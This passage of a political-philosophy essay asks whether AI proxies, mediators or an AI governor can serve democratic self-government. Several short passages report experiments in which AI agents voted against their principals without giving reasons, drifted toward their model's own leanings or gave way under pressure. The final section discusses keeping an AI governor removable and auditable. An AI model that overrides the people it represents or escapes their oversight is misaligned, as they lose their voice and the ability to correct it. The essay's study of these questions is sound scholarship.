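The predicting proxy is harder to classify. Earlier in *The Social Contract*, Rousseau says that a people can want what a certain man wants today but cannot promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow. He worries that the ruler and the people will come to want different things. This objection doesn't apply to a perfect predictor, which would track every change in Ana's will. One can still object that a forecast of her decision isn't yet a decision.

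Rousseau would also object to proxies that learn from shopping and reading habits. He thought a citizen in the assembly should ask whether a law serves the common good, not whether he would like it. Ana's purchases are better evidence of what she likes than of how she judges the common good. A proxy could learn how she reasons about the common good only from occasions when she has done so, which is a reason for her to keep doing it.

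Hannah Arendt's *On Revolution* (1963) describes political action as a good in itself. She argues that American colonists attended town meetings partly because they enjoyed it, and that they called this enjoyment "public happiness". She also admires the local councils that ordinary people formed in several revolutions, including in Russia in 1917 and Hungary in 1956, before parties or armies took the councils' power away. In her view, representatives can look after people's interests but cannot act or hold opinions for them, because people form opinions by arguing with one another in public.

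Arendt and Rousseau therefore ask different things of Ana. Rousseau thought well-informed citizens would find the general will most reliably if they did not confer before voting, so he might be satisfied if she read the proposals alone and marked her own ballot. For Arendt, that would leave out the most important part, which is appearing among her neighbours, saying what she thinks and hearing the replies.

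A defender of proxies can accept that Arendt has described something valuable and still deny that self-government requires it. A couple may love planning their wedding together, but they would not lose control of it if they chose the date and guest list and left the rest to a friend. Arendt needs the further premise that people are free only while acting in public. Many people would say instead that they are free when nobody else runs their lives.

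### The liberty to stay at home

Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-French writer and politician, argued in an 1819 Paris lecture, *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, that citizens of the ancient republics were free because they decided on war, laws and trials together in the public square. But the same community could dictate their religion and supervise their family life. For modern people, he said, freedom means the right to speak, work, worship, travel and use their property without anyone's permission, along with some influence on the government.

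Constant attributes the change to different circumstances rather than moral decline. Ancient republics were small, so each citizen's vote had a real effect, and using it was "a vivid and repeated pleasure". In a large country nobody can see the effect of one vote. Without slaves to do their work, 20,000 Athenian citizens could not have spent every day in debate. Modern people have jobs to do and pleasures that the ancients lacked. If they gave up private life for politics, they "would give more to obtain less". He blames some of the disasters of the French Revolution on leaders who had learned from Rousseau and the abbé de Mably to force ancient liberty on people who didn't want it.

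Rousseau had also noticed how much time it takes to participate in person. The Greeks could assemble constantly, he wrote, because slaves worked for them, and he wondered whether liberty can survive without slavery. He was not defending slavery, but he had no good answer to how citizens would find the time without it.

How much time politics takes depends heavily on the number of decisions. If Ana spent half an hour on each of the town's ten items, she would need five hours a year, which would barely affect her private life. A citizen who spent ten minutes on each of the 9,000 bills that one American Congress considered would need 1,500 hours over two years, or more than 14 hours a week. Few people with a job and children could do that. Constant's argument is therefore strong against direct democracy for a nation, but it hardly excuses skipping a town's yearly budget.

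However, some people can spare those five hours more easily than others. A meeting on a weekday evening suits a retired homeowner better than a nurse on night shifts. Suppose that half the town's adults own their homes and half rent, and that 80 percent of owners oppose the playing field while 80 percent of renters want it, so the town is evenly divided. If 90 owners and 30 renters attend the meeting, the field loses by 78 votes to 42. If faithful proxies also voted for the 880 people who stayed away, the result would be a tie. Those who insist on personal attendance have to explain why people with free evenings should decide the matter.

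People who think citizens must take part themselves can answer that a town can include busy people without AI proxies. It can offer childcare, pay people for their time as courts pay jurors, or let everyone vote from home over several weeks. It could also draw 12 residents by lot to examine each item in depth. Ten such panels a year would need 120 people, so in a town of 1,000, each resident would serve about once in eight years. Mill thought that private citizens benefit from public duties even if they perform them rarely. But none of these measures would enable one person to take part in hundreds of national decisions.

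Constant calls representation "a proxy" that busy people give to a few others, and compares it to a rich man hiring stewards. Unless the rich man is an idiot, he watches the stewards and learns enough about his affairs to judge their work. Citizens must likewise watch their representatives and be able to remove them. By this standard, the 91 Habermolt users probably supervised their agents too little, since only eight of them had ever revised an agent's opinion.

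Constant also warned that people absorbed in private life may give up their share of power too easily, and that those in authority will encourage this by offering to take care of everyone's happiness. He ended the lecture close to Mill's position, calling political liberty the most effective means of self-development. So Constant supports Ana's right to delegate, but his lecture also implies that she would lose something by doing so.

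### What people preferred when they tried both

Anthis and colleagues had each of the 746 Americans in their budget study speak directly in one discussion, send an agent to another, and leave a third budget to a single AI model as a baseline. The order was random, and the topics came from a set of six on AI safety. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited participants to match the American population in age, gender, race and political affiliation.

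Most participants preferred taking part themselves. The agents came second on all four measures, and the researchers report how much of the gap between the baseline and direct discussion the agents closed. On the satisfaction questionnaire, the agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the baseline and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it, so the agents closed 68 percent of the gap.

| Measure | Agents above baseline | Direct discussion above baseline | Share of gap recovered |
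|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness of the process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The first two percentages come from the study, and the other two come from applying the same division to its effect sizes. On fairness, the difference between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance. On satisfaction, the agents do less well when participants compare the three processes side by side or rate them as they happen.

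These percentages also depend on the choice of baseline. If people had been another 0.38 standard deviations less satisfied with the baseline process, the agents would have recovered 84 percent of the gap in satisfaction (0.64 / 0.76) without getting any better. A baseline closer to what citizens have now, such as voting for a representative every few years, might give quite a different figure.

The more serious limitation is that participants in the "direct" discussion debated only with AI agents, four of them playing invented characters, while another AI wrote the budget. Nobody got to know a neighbour or had to face someone who would lose out from the decision, so the study left out most of what Mill and Arendt valued. Asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly, but they had not tried such a discussion. Some found the AI debaters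 hard to keep up with, which may have made direct discussion less attractive than a human meeting would be. But human meetings can also be unpleasant and slow, so the bias could go either way.

Participants may misjudge how fairly the process works. In the separate experiment with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what each person had wanted. If Ana wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four priorities and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 points. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a match of 90. Instructions to write longer messages or cooperate less affected influence, and agents that spoke later had more of it. Instructions to argue more logically made no significant difference. A resident could lose influence because her agent spoke first, and still find the process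 fair because she never learns that the order mattered. When asked about the risk of manipulation, however, 80 percent of the human participants were at least moderately worried.

### What a preference can show

People in the study preferred to speak for themselves, even though most agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction, so better predictions might not close it. One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". This is consistent with people valuing making the argument themselves, as Arendt did. But they may also have enjoyed debating more than watching, or have trusted themselves to answer objections that the agent would miss. The ratings aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

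Ratings collected within minutes also cannot test whether taking part improves people, since someone can enjoy a discussion without learning anything from it, or benefit from exercise they hate. Mill would be especially unimpressed by satisfied users, because under the good despotism he describes, people have come to consent to giving up their own mental activity. In the study, participants who already used AI more were more satisfied with every process. If AI use spreads, satisfaction with agents may rise for that reason alone, even if something valuable has been lost.

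But if we accept this reply, nothing people say about proxies can count against Mill, because disliking proxies is taken to show that participation is valuable, and liking them to show only that passivity has corrupted people. It would be fairer to look for the losses he predicted, such as residents knowing less about the town or caring less about those who lose a vote.

Simulated people's satisfaction is even weaker evidence, because a town that tested proxies on simulated people who were too easily satisfied could conclude that almost any decision was popular. Anthis and colleagues first had agents write rules for groups of AI agents in 1,000 simulated discussions. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round, so the researchers switched to dividing a fixed budget so that somebody had to lose.

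Preferences are much better evidence of how much a policy would burden people. If half the residents would rather send an agent than attend a meeting, a rule that requires attendance burdens them, even if attending would do them good. The study probably understates that burden, because it recruited people who had time to take online surveys.

### May a town ask everyone to take part?

Suppose Ana loves the budget meeting and her neighbour Ben would rather coach football. If politics is valuable only as part of the good life Ana has chosen, she has no more right to make Ben attend than he has to make her play football. John Rawls made a related distinction in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He accepted that a free society may need active citizens to protect everyone's basic liberties, but he rejected the idea that the state should treat politics as the main part of a good life, because reasonable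 people disagree about whether it is.

Arendt did not want to force anyone to take part either. She thought that people who stayed out of her councils would be excluding themselves, and she called freedom from politics one of the most important liberties since antiquity. But in her system, those who stayed out would also have no say in public business. Ben's proxy would let him coach football and still have a say in the budget. Arendt would not call that political freedom, but it would give him more say than he would have if he stayed out of her councils.

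Ben can have a duty to take part without sharing Ana's love of politics. Courts summon jurors whether or not they find the work fulfilling, and the town could treat a vote on closing the school the same way. The town also needs enough people who can recognize when the proxies have gone wrong. Ben benefits from their vigilance as much as anyone, so the town can fairly ask him to do his share, as it asks him to help pay for a fire brigade he may never need.

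How much it can ask depends on how well participation builds that ability. The modest effects in the jury and Lisbon studies would support a small duty, such as voting personally on a couple of items a year and occasionally serving on a panel, but not compulsory attendance at every meeting.

Ben's absence does disadvantage Ana, because she cannot hold a public argument alone. If 700 residents send predicting proxies, she can still go to the hall, but most of the people she wants to persuade are at home and their votes are already settled. She has no right to make them attend, but she can reasonably ask the town to hold the meeting before any proxy votes, and to have each proxy pass on the best arguments from the hall to the resident it represents. Ben could then read her case for the playing field on his phone after football practice and change his vote.

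## Must collective deliberation be carried out by humans?

In that arrangement people still do the arguing, and Ben's proxy only brings him the results. A defender of proxies may ask why the proxies shouldn't do the arguing as well. Most citizens of large democracies have never debated a bill. They elect people to do it for them, and we usually still say that they govern themselves. A proxy serves one person instead of thousands, and its principal can correct or dismiss it at any time. So, according to this parity argument, if people govern themselves by acting through a member of parliament, they should also do so by acting through AI proxies.

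The parity argument assumes that citizens govern themselves through elected representatives, and that an AI proxy is like a representative in the respects that matter. Rousseau rejected the first assumption, and Pitkin came to agree with him. In a 2004 essay quoted in Broersen's *Democracy beyond representation* (2019), she wrote that representative democracy has "become a substitute for popular self-government, not its enactment". If she is right, the parity argument can show at most that proxies would be no worse than parliaments.

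The political theorist Bernard Manin takes a position in between. In *Is representative democracy really democratic?* (Landemore 2008), an interview with him and Nadia Urbinati, he describes representative government as a mixture. It is democratic because voters can dismiss those who govern them, but undemocratic because an elite governs and need not do what voters want. Ana's proxy has no such freedom under (b) or (c), so in this respect it is more democratic than a member of parliament. But Manin also lists features that representative governments have kept since the eighteenth century, including the requirement that public decisions survive a debate. He regards debate as a test of decisions rather than a way of making them. If a thousand proxies voted without debating, their decisions would not face that test.

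### Representation as an exchange

The parity argument's second assumption has met more resistance. The political scientist David Plotke, whom Broersen counts among the leading defenders of representation, denies that representation is a poor replacement for participation. He argues that the opposite of representation is exclusion, and the opposite of participation is abstention. For Plotke, citizens are represented when someone they have authorized pursues their political aims and keeps talking with them about what those aims are.

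A proxy could meet much of this definition. It can interview Ana, act on what she tells it and come back with questions. It might end the exclusion of a resident whom nobody has ever consulted. But the conversation is private, so if Ana changes her aims after talking to her proxy, the other residents haven't heard why and had no chance to influence her.

Urbinati cares most about this public side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sees a representative as an advocate who is passionately attached to the voters' cause but keeps some independence of judgment. Urbinati (2006), in *O que torna a representação democrática?*, describes representation as a circular process between the state and society. Parties and associations carry citizens' opinions into parliament, citizens react to the debates there, and their reactions feed back into parliament. This gives people a voice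 between elections as well as on polling day.

She also told Landemore that political representation violates the rules of private representation. A lawyer represents a client as a private person, and the client can dismiss the lawyer at will. A member of parliament represents each voter as an equal part of the people, and a voter can't dismiss the member over a disagreeable speech. By this standard, Ana's proxy resembles a lawyer more than a political representative because she controls it so closely, even though that control looked like an advantage in the parity argument.

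Urbinati says that if representatives had no connection to the citizens outside, each would speak only for himself, and parliament would resemble a direct democracy. A chamber of 1,000 proxies, each speaking for one principal, would be similar. A defender of proxies could welcome the comparison and say that the chamber should replace the town meeting, not the council. But the principals would not hear one another, as residents at a town meeting do.

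If the town elects a council of ten, ten residents have to listen to the case against closing the school, live with the result and explain their votes to the neighbours. If 1,000 proxies debate the closure instead, no resident has to do any of this. The loss also depends on how many people use proxies. If only Ana sends one to a meeting, her neighbours still hear her case, although she does not hear theirs. If everyone sends one, no resident hears any of the cases the proxies make.

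Defenders of proxies can restore part of the circle. The library users' association could publish its proxy's positions, defend them in the local newspaper and revise them when members object. It would then be a small political party that uses software to cast its votes. The more a proxy system works like this, the better the parity argument fits it, and the less it resembles 1,000 personal assistants.

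### Reasons for those who lose

The deliberative democrat Jürgen Habermas argued that a proper debate should be decided only by what he called the unforced force of the better argument, and not by threats, money or bargaining power. Joshua Cohen, another deliberative democrat, wrote in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) that a decision is legitimate only if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it.

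Deliberation has two purposes in these theories, one of which is to justify decisions. If the town votes by 600 to 400 to close the school, the 400 have to accept the closure and help pay for the buses. The vote count explains why they lost but gives them no reason to think the closure is right. The majority owes them reasons they could accept as equals, such as the cost per pupil and a plan for the children with the longest journeys.

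The other purpose of deliberation is to change what people want. Cohen points out that someone who can't find a reason that persuades others may stop wanting the thing. Suppose Ana favours the playing field because it would raise the value of her house. That won't persuade renters, so at a meeting she has to look for a better reason, perhaps that children in the flats have nowhere to play. While making this case, she may realize that a site next to the flats would suit the children better than the one next to her house. If her proxy argues for her, it can find the same reason, but Ana still wants the field next to her house.

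Defenders of proxies can point out that Cohen asks whether people *could* agree. Proxies don't get tired, so they might find more decisions that pass this test than residents do at a late-evening meeting. But Cohen wants real institutions to copy the ideal procedure as far as they can, because it is hard to know what free and equal people would accept without letting them try to agree. Justification is also something one person gives to another. If the majority's proxy explains the school's closure to a parent's proxy, the parent has not yet received a reason.

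Critics think deliberative theory expects too much of politics. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* describes actual democracy as a struggle over power and resources, which at its best stays peaceful and produces some fair policies. If parliaments can function through bargaining and party discipline, it seems unfair to require careful philosophical argument from AI proxies.

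However, the same essay draws on Pitkin for a distinction that poses a problem for proxies, between giving information about people and acting for them. A map gives information about a country but can't act for it. Similarly, a group that resembles the public can inform others about what the public thinks, but the resemblance doesn't give it authority to commit anyone or make it answerable to anyone afterwards. The essay makes this point about panels of citizens that AI companies convene, but a debate among predicting proxies also starts out as information about what residents would say. It becomes the residents' decision only if they have authorized it as one, and the critics' realism about politics doesn't provide that authorization.

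### Lafont's case against blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont's book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) makes the most detailed case against letting others deliberate in citizens' place. She accepts delegation and does not argue for direct democracy, but she objects to blind deference. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) defines this as deferring to someone without any reason to expect that their decisions will match those one would have made oneself after thinking about the matter with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about sewage and picks a candidate who shares her values does not.

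Lafont uses the idea mainly against citizens' assemblies with the power to decide. Suppose 100 residents, chosen by lot, study the school for a month and vote 60 to 40 to close it. The panel mirrors the town, so it probably contains people who think like Ana. But she can't know in advance whether they will be among the 60 or the 40, so she has no reason to expect the majority to decide as she would have. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, an article about the book of the same name, adds that members change as they deliberate. After a month they know much more than their neighbours, who may no longer see them as people like themselves.

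A predicting proxy does better on this test than the panel. If it has matched Ana's votes for years, she has an excellent reason to expect it to match her next one, and a better reason than most voters have for trusting their member of parliament. The trustee in (d) fails the test if Ana appoints it only because it decides well. Lafont argues that a citizen who defers to the majority because majorities are usually right still defers blindly, since a correct decision may conflict with everything the citizen values.

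Predictive proxies would also avoid a problem that Lafont sees with assemblies. She imagines a proposal that 65 percent of voters would support, but that gets 80 percent because people without an opinion copy the assembly's recommendation. Opponents then face what looks like overwhelming support. In a town of 1,000 voters, about 430 would have to copy the recommendation to produce this result (430 plus 65 percent of the other 570 is about 800). If those 430 would otherwise have split like everyone else, accurate proxies would keep the vote at 65 percent.

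This advantage shrinks once the proxies start to deliberate. Ana can judge from her record of matching votes how well the proxy predicts the views she already has, but not whether, after listening to 999 others, it will change its position where she would have changed hers. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which AI agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's own leanings during a debate. If Ana's proxy drifts too, she has less reason to expect agreement with each further round, and she could end up deferring to it as blindly as to the panel.

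The second part of Lafont's argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that whoever holds power over others has to give them reasons and risk losing the argument. She describes a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if the mother is certain that he is wrong, she owes him an answer to his actual objections, so that he can come to accept the rule instead of merely obeying it. In another version, she forbids him to eat a vegan diet, and his arguments eventually persuade her. On this view, citizens who want to bind one another have to change one another's minds, and Lafont denies that they can delegate this to a few people who think for them.

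A majority that sends proxies runs no such risk. Ana's proxy can answer every objection from the school's parents while she watches television, without her hearing any of them. Proxies are worse than the panel here, because the panel required at least 100 residents to listen. So a faithful proxy fares better than a citizens' assembly under Lafont's definition of blind deference, but her reason for valuing deliberation gives stronger grounds for rejecting a chamber of proxies.

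Ana's consent would not change Lafont's mind. Mansbridge suggested that deference is not blind if citizens authorize it and can withdraw the authorization. Lafont replies that people who appoint a dictator do not live in a democracy just because they can dismiss him later. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, Lafont adds that good decisions and equal power are not enough either. If citizens can't tell whether a law rests on reasons they could endorse, they are alienated from it, even if nobody dominates them. The comparison with a dictator seems too strong for a proxy that brings Ana a draft ballot every time, but it is fair for one she appoints and forgets.

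### Thirty agents in a chamber

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how the thirty Stanford students put their agents into a small legislature, a week after testing how well the same agents predicted the students' votes. The agents voted on the three shareholder proposals that had most divided the class. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make public statements, offer other agents tokens for their votes, and accept such offers. Once an agent accepted a deal, the program enforced the promised vote, regardless of the agent's later output. The students could read their own agents' reasoning on a private screen but could not edit, redirect or veto anything.

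One student's agent sold its vote on the proposal he cared about least for a large number of tokens, then spent them on the two proposals that mattered more to him. Nobody had told it to trade votes according to importance. The student finished with the most tokens in the class and thought this trade reflected his preferences better than anything else the agent did. The article acknowledges that it may have been a fluke.

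Another agent voted against its student on all three proposals and failed to make any deals. The student followed its log as this happened but couldn't tell why, because the agent recorded no clear reason. A third student's agent switched sides on the proposal she cared about most, also without a clear reason. She suspected that during training she had told it what she believed but not how strongly, so it gave way under pressure from the other agents.

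These reversals matter for the theory of deliberation because a representative who changes sides after a debate may be doing what Burke wanted. The third student's agent might have switched because of a good argument, but it might also have misread the proposal or given in to pressure. Without a stated reason, neither she nor anyone who had relied on her vote could tell whether the agent had been persuaded or had malfunctioned. A human legislator who switched without explanation would at least have to face questions.

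Many agents also paid tokens to others that already intended to vote their way. If 17 of 30 agents support a proposal and it needs 16 votes, paying one of the 17 does not add a vote. Such a payment could still have locked in a supporter before an opponent made a better offer, since the program enforced every deal. But the students who watched the payments saw no sign of a coherent plan.

Today's much more capable models would probably waste fewer tokens, but they would still lack information that the students never supplied. To trade votes, an agent needs information about what its principal would give up for what, and where she would refuse any deal. Almost none of the agents had this. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents would behave when their principals' money was at stake.

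The chamber's design favoured buying votes over giving reasons, so its failures don't show that agents are incapable of deliberating. The class's instructor had tried a setting with more debate in an earlier project, where Claude agents with conflicting goals proposed policies, amended them and wrote their own constitution. Over twelve sessions the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000. By then the agents spent nearly all their debating time on procedural amendments, and in their messages they expressed concern about loopholes they could no longer track. More debate among agents did not produce a text that a citizen could easily read and judge.

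### AI as mediator

AI can also help people deliberate without taking their place. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, in which a language model drafts group statements and people criticize them, as in the experiment by Jarrett and colleagues. Anthis and colleagues report that participants often preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. Group members also tended to move towards a shared view.

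Michael Henry Tessler, who had led that project, and his colleagues returned to it in January 2026 in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* They start from the political scientist James Fishkin's point that it is hard to have mass participation, serious deliberation and political equality together. A town meeting open to everyone tends to become a series of speeches, while a small panel can deliberate well but leaves most people out. Tessler and his colleagues suggest that an AI mediator could ease this conflict by serving many groups at once, treating their members fairly and supplying reliable information, but they think much research is needed first.

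From a deliberative point of view, the important difference from a proxy is that people supply the opinions and decide whether the statement is acceptable. If Ana reads a draft that takes account of the renters' worries, she has encountered those worries herself, even though a machine wrote the sentence. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* turns this difference into the principle that AI should add to active citizenship and not replace it. The paper also calls for participants to respect one another, be included equally and keep their autonomy, and it says developers should judge such systems by the quality of the discussion instead of by how long people stay on the platform.

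A mediator still has power. In the experiment by Jarrett and colleagues, the mediator seemed to give little weight to unusual critiques. That would be a serious fault in a town where 20 families depend on the school bus, but those families could read the statement, see that it left out the bus, and say so. If proxies wrote the critiques too, the omission might reach the final statement before any parent saw it.

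Mediation takes up participants' time, which proxies save. Anthis and colleagues point out that a mediator needs a human contribution when the process calls for one. Mediation makes Ana's evening more productive, but she still has to give up the evening. So it can't replace proxies for a resident who would never turn up, or for a ballot with hundreds of items.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instead reconstructs opposing viewpoints from the public record of elected representatives. Building agents this way doesn't require collecting any data about citizens. The agents can debate one another, and nobody has to treat their conclusions as anyone's vote. Citizens would read the debate as they would a newspaper that prints several opinions.

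### Could people learn from their proxies' debate?

Some of what deliberation does for people might survive if residents read what the proxies said to one another. Lafont sees deliberation as a process that goes on for years in many places, including the press, the courts and everyday talk, with different people taking part at different times, rather than as one large conversation in a room. Newspapers improve this process although most readers never write for them, and a published debate between proxies could improve it too.

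The most relevant evidence comes from the budget study by Anthis and colleagues, in which participants' preferred budgets changed almost as much after an agent had spoken for them as after they had joined the discussion themselves. But the agent had interviewed the participants first, and the interview may have prompted some of the change, so the result doesn't establish that following a debate works almost as well as taking part. Even the direct discussion had only one human in it, so the comparison can't show what people learn from each other.

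Arguments from AI can change minds. In the trial with the farming cooperative, analysts adopted an agent's arguments and seldom mentioned where they came from. This is as worrying as it is encouraging, because most of the analysts heard a good case for only one side. A transcript of a real dispute between proxies would at least contain the opposing case. No study so far has compared people who read such a transcript with people who read a human debate on the same question.

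A deliberation among proxies could, in practice, produce a record too long for residents to read. If 1,000 proxies each wrote 100 words on each of the ten budget items, the record would run to a million words. At 250 words a minute, Ana would need almost 67 hours to read it. She would therefore read a summary, and whoever wrote it would decide which arguments reached her. Many residents might not read even the summary, given how few of the users described in *Habermolt* ever corrected their agents.

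Reading a transcript is also one-way communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Mansbridge's distinction between two ways of giving an account. In the first, one side explains a decision without taking questions, as the United States Supreme Court does when it issues an opinion. In the second, both sides ask and answer questions, and they may discover that they no longer agree. A transcript belongs to the first kind. Ana could question her own proxy about its vote, which would be a real improvement, but her questions would not reach the neighbour whose argument had won.

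Timing also matters, because if Ana reads the proxies' reasons after the vote, she can change her mind only about next year's budget. Reading them then still has some value. Lafont defends constitutional courts partly because they give the losing side reasons it can attack when it tries to reopen the question. Residents who lose the school could use a transcript in the same way, provided it gives the reasons that determined the votes. Publishing the debate a few weeks before the vote and letting residents make up their own minds would be much more useful. Lafont recommends such a role for citizens' assemblies, which she argues should give the public information and arguments without deciding for it.

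### Who decides when proxies form the town's will?

People who say that a town governs itself may mean that the town as a whole, rather than each resident individually, makes its own decisions. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, the philosopher Christian List sets three conditions for being an agent: it must represent its surroundings in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd walking through a station does not.

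Pooling answers is not enough to make a group an agent. List mentions a 1990s study by Nicholas Miller, who used multiple-choice exams from the University of Maryland and imagined a student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This student did far better on average than the real ones. But the students had not taken the exams as a group, and the class had no goals of its own. Similarly, a tally of proxy votes could produce a good decision that the town had not set out to make.

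A group that acts also needs its decisions to be compatible, and voting item by item can't guarantee this. Suppose the town can afford either the library roof or the playing field, but must raise taxes to pay for both.

| Residents | Roof | Field | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Yes | No | No |
| 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 300 | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Passes, 700 to 300 | Passes, 600 to 400 | Fails, 300 to 700 |

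A town can vote for two projects and refuse to pay for them even if every resident's views are consistent. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit use conflicts like this one to argue that a group must sometimes notice the conflict and overrule the majority on at least one question if it is to act coherently.

At a meeting, the residents would notice the conflict and argue about what to give up. Proxies that fill in ballots by predicting residents' votes would not notice it, but proxies that deliberate could notice and repair it, perhaps by dropping the field. The town would then have a workable budget and still meet List's conditions, since it would keep accounts, pursue the projects in its budget and hire builders. But the proxies would have chosen the roof instead of the field, and choices of this kind make a group's will more than the sum of its members' opinions.

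The town can remain an agent even if its residents don't direct it. A company that replaces its whole workforce is still the same company in law. List notes that the law can hold a company liable even when no employee is to blame, and a town is in a similar position. If the proxies pass a budget that breaks a contract with a builder, the town has to pay, and the money comes from residents who took no part in the decision.

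The proxies might even become a group agent of their own, since they would share information about the budget, pursue an outcome and act through their votes. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that populations of interacting AI agents can develop collective biases that no individual agent has. If such a bias affected the town's budget, it would not come from any resident or any single proxy, and Ana would not find it by examining her own proxy.

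In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas argued that popular sovereignty lies in the public communication through which citizens' opinions influence parliaments and courts. On this view, the "self" in "self-government" is not a large person with a will of its own, so it would not matter whether the town counts as an agent. But the communication has to start with citizens and reach them again, and a debate that only proxies conduct and hear does neither.

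On either view, the conflict between the roof, the field and taxes is a good point at which to consult the residents again. The proxies could report that the three majority decisions can't all be carried out and ask each resident which one to give up. If Ana is one of the 300 who wanted both projects and would have paid higher taxes, she would have to decide for herself which project to give up, after hearing what her neighbours would rather keep.

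## Can a people govern itself if it hands daily government to an AI?

A single AI governor would not have to reconcile the decisions of a town's 1,000 proxies. It could set a consistent budget for Ana's town and hire builders to mend the library roof without anyone casting a vote. Ana would have no proxy or vote in the decision about the roof. She and her neighbours could govern themselves only as a body, by deciding whether the AI governs and on what terms.

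### Sovereign and government

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract*, denied that anyone can represent the people's will, but he accepted that they could hire others to carry it out. He begins Book III, chapter 1, by arguing that every free action a person takes needs a will that decides on it and a power that performs it. A paralysed man who wants to run stays where he is, and so does a healthy man who doesn't want to.

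For Rousseau, the will of a state is the power to make laws, and it belongs to the people as a body, whom he calls the sovereign. The government applies those laws to particular people and cases. It has no contract with the people. They employ it, and they can limit, change or take back its power whenever they choose. Rousseau thought that only a people of gods could carry out all their own laws.

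For Rousseau, a law must be general. A rule that taxes every home in proportion to its value is a law, while hiring a builder for the library is an act of government. So an AI governor could hire the builder, but if it wrote the tax rule it would be doing the sovereign's job, even if the residents liked the rule. Oddly, the governor, rather than Ana, would then decide most of the ten items on her ballot.

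### Two questions at fixed dates

Rousseau expected every government to try to keep its power permanently. His example in chapter 18 is the decemvirs, ten Roman magistrates who won office for a year, kept it for a second, and then tried to stay by forbidding the popular assemblies to meet. His remedy is assemblies that meet on fixed dates without being summoned. A government that stops one of these assemblies is openly breaking the law.

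Each assembly opens with two questions that nobody may drop. The people vote on whether to keep the present form of government and, separately, on whether to leave it in the hands of those now in charge.

For Ana's town, the questions would be whether any AI should govern and whether the present one should. Suppose 350 residents want to keep the present AI, 300 want a different AI, and 350 want an elected council back. In separate votes, the town would decide 650 to 350 to keep government by AI, and by the same margin to dismiss the present AI. If the ballot offered only the present AI or a council, and the 300 preferred any AI to a council, the present AI would stay in office even though 650 residents wanted to replace it.

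If residents vote to confirm an AI model in March and its developer replaces it with a new version in June, they have never confirmed the system that now governs them. This problem doesn't arise with a mayor, who remains the same person between votes. Since a vote after every small repair would be unreasonable, the town could run the old and new versions on its last 100 decisions and hold another vote only if the two disagreed on more than a few.

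### How long may a sovereign sleep?

In *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2015), the historian Richard Tuck follows the distinction between sovereignty and government through seventeenth- and eighteenth-century political thought. According to a review in the London Review of Books, he traces it to the French jurist Jean Bodin and says that Rousseau accepted it but claimed it as his own. The book takes its title from an image in Hobbes. In a 2018 lecture on the book, Neil Walker sees Hobbes's version of the distinction as an early form of the modern division between a constitution that the people establish and the government that works under it.

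Hobbes developed the image in *De Cive* (1642). A king who lets someone else rule while he sleeps is still king, because he takes his power back when he wakes. A people who elect a ruler and go home likewise keep their sovereignty if they have fixed a time and place to meet again. If they can meet only when the ruler calls them, they have given their sovereignty away. A promise from the ruler to call them makes no difference, because the assembly that received it no longer exists unless he revives it.

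On this account, how long the people sleep matters less than whether they can wake without the ruler's permission. Tuck's book is also a history of the constitutional referendum, which lets them do so. The voters of Massachusetts, for example, rejected one constitution in 1778, accepted another in 1780, and left ordinary laws to a legislature. This arrangement leaves more to the government than Rousseau seems to allow. A town that adopted it could let an AI governor write even the tax rule, within limits the residents had approved.

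Still, a town has reasons to keep the intervals between votes short. If adults live there for 60 years on average and vote on the governor every 20, about a third will have come of age since the last vote by the time the next one is held, and will never have had a say. With a vote every five years, the share is about one in 12. A later vote also can't undo every decision. Residents who dismiss the governor in year five may be unable to reopen a school it closed in year one. Rousseau advised that the stronger the government, the more often the sovereign should show itself, and an AI that runs every department at once would be a very strong government.

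### What would make a "no" effective?

Residents could vote unanimously to dismiss an AI governor and still lack the power to remove it, like Rousseau's paralysed man, who wants to run but cannot.

To vote sensibly, residents first need to know how the governor has performed, from someone other than the governor. Human auditors could check a random sample of its work. If it made 2,000 decisions a year and 40 were bad, a sample of 100 would include at least one bad decision about 87 percent of the time, but the auditors would still have to recognize it as bad. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the United Nations Security Council in September that AI systems could make decisions people no longer understand or control. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within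 20 years nobody will be able to follow what happens in finance or politics. If that happened, an audit would be little use, and residents could judge the governor only by results, such as how their roads and taxes compared with those of a town that had kept its council.

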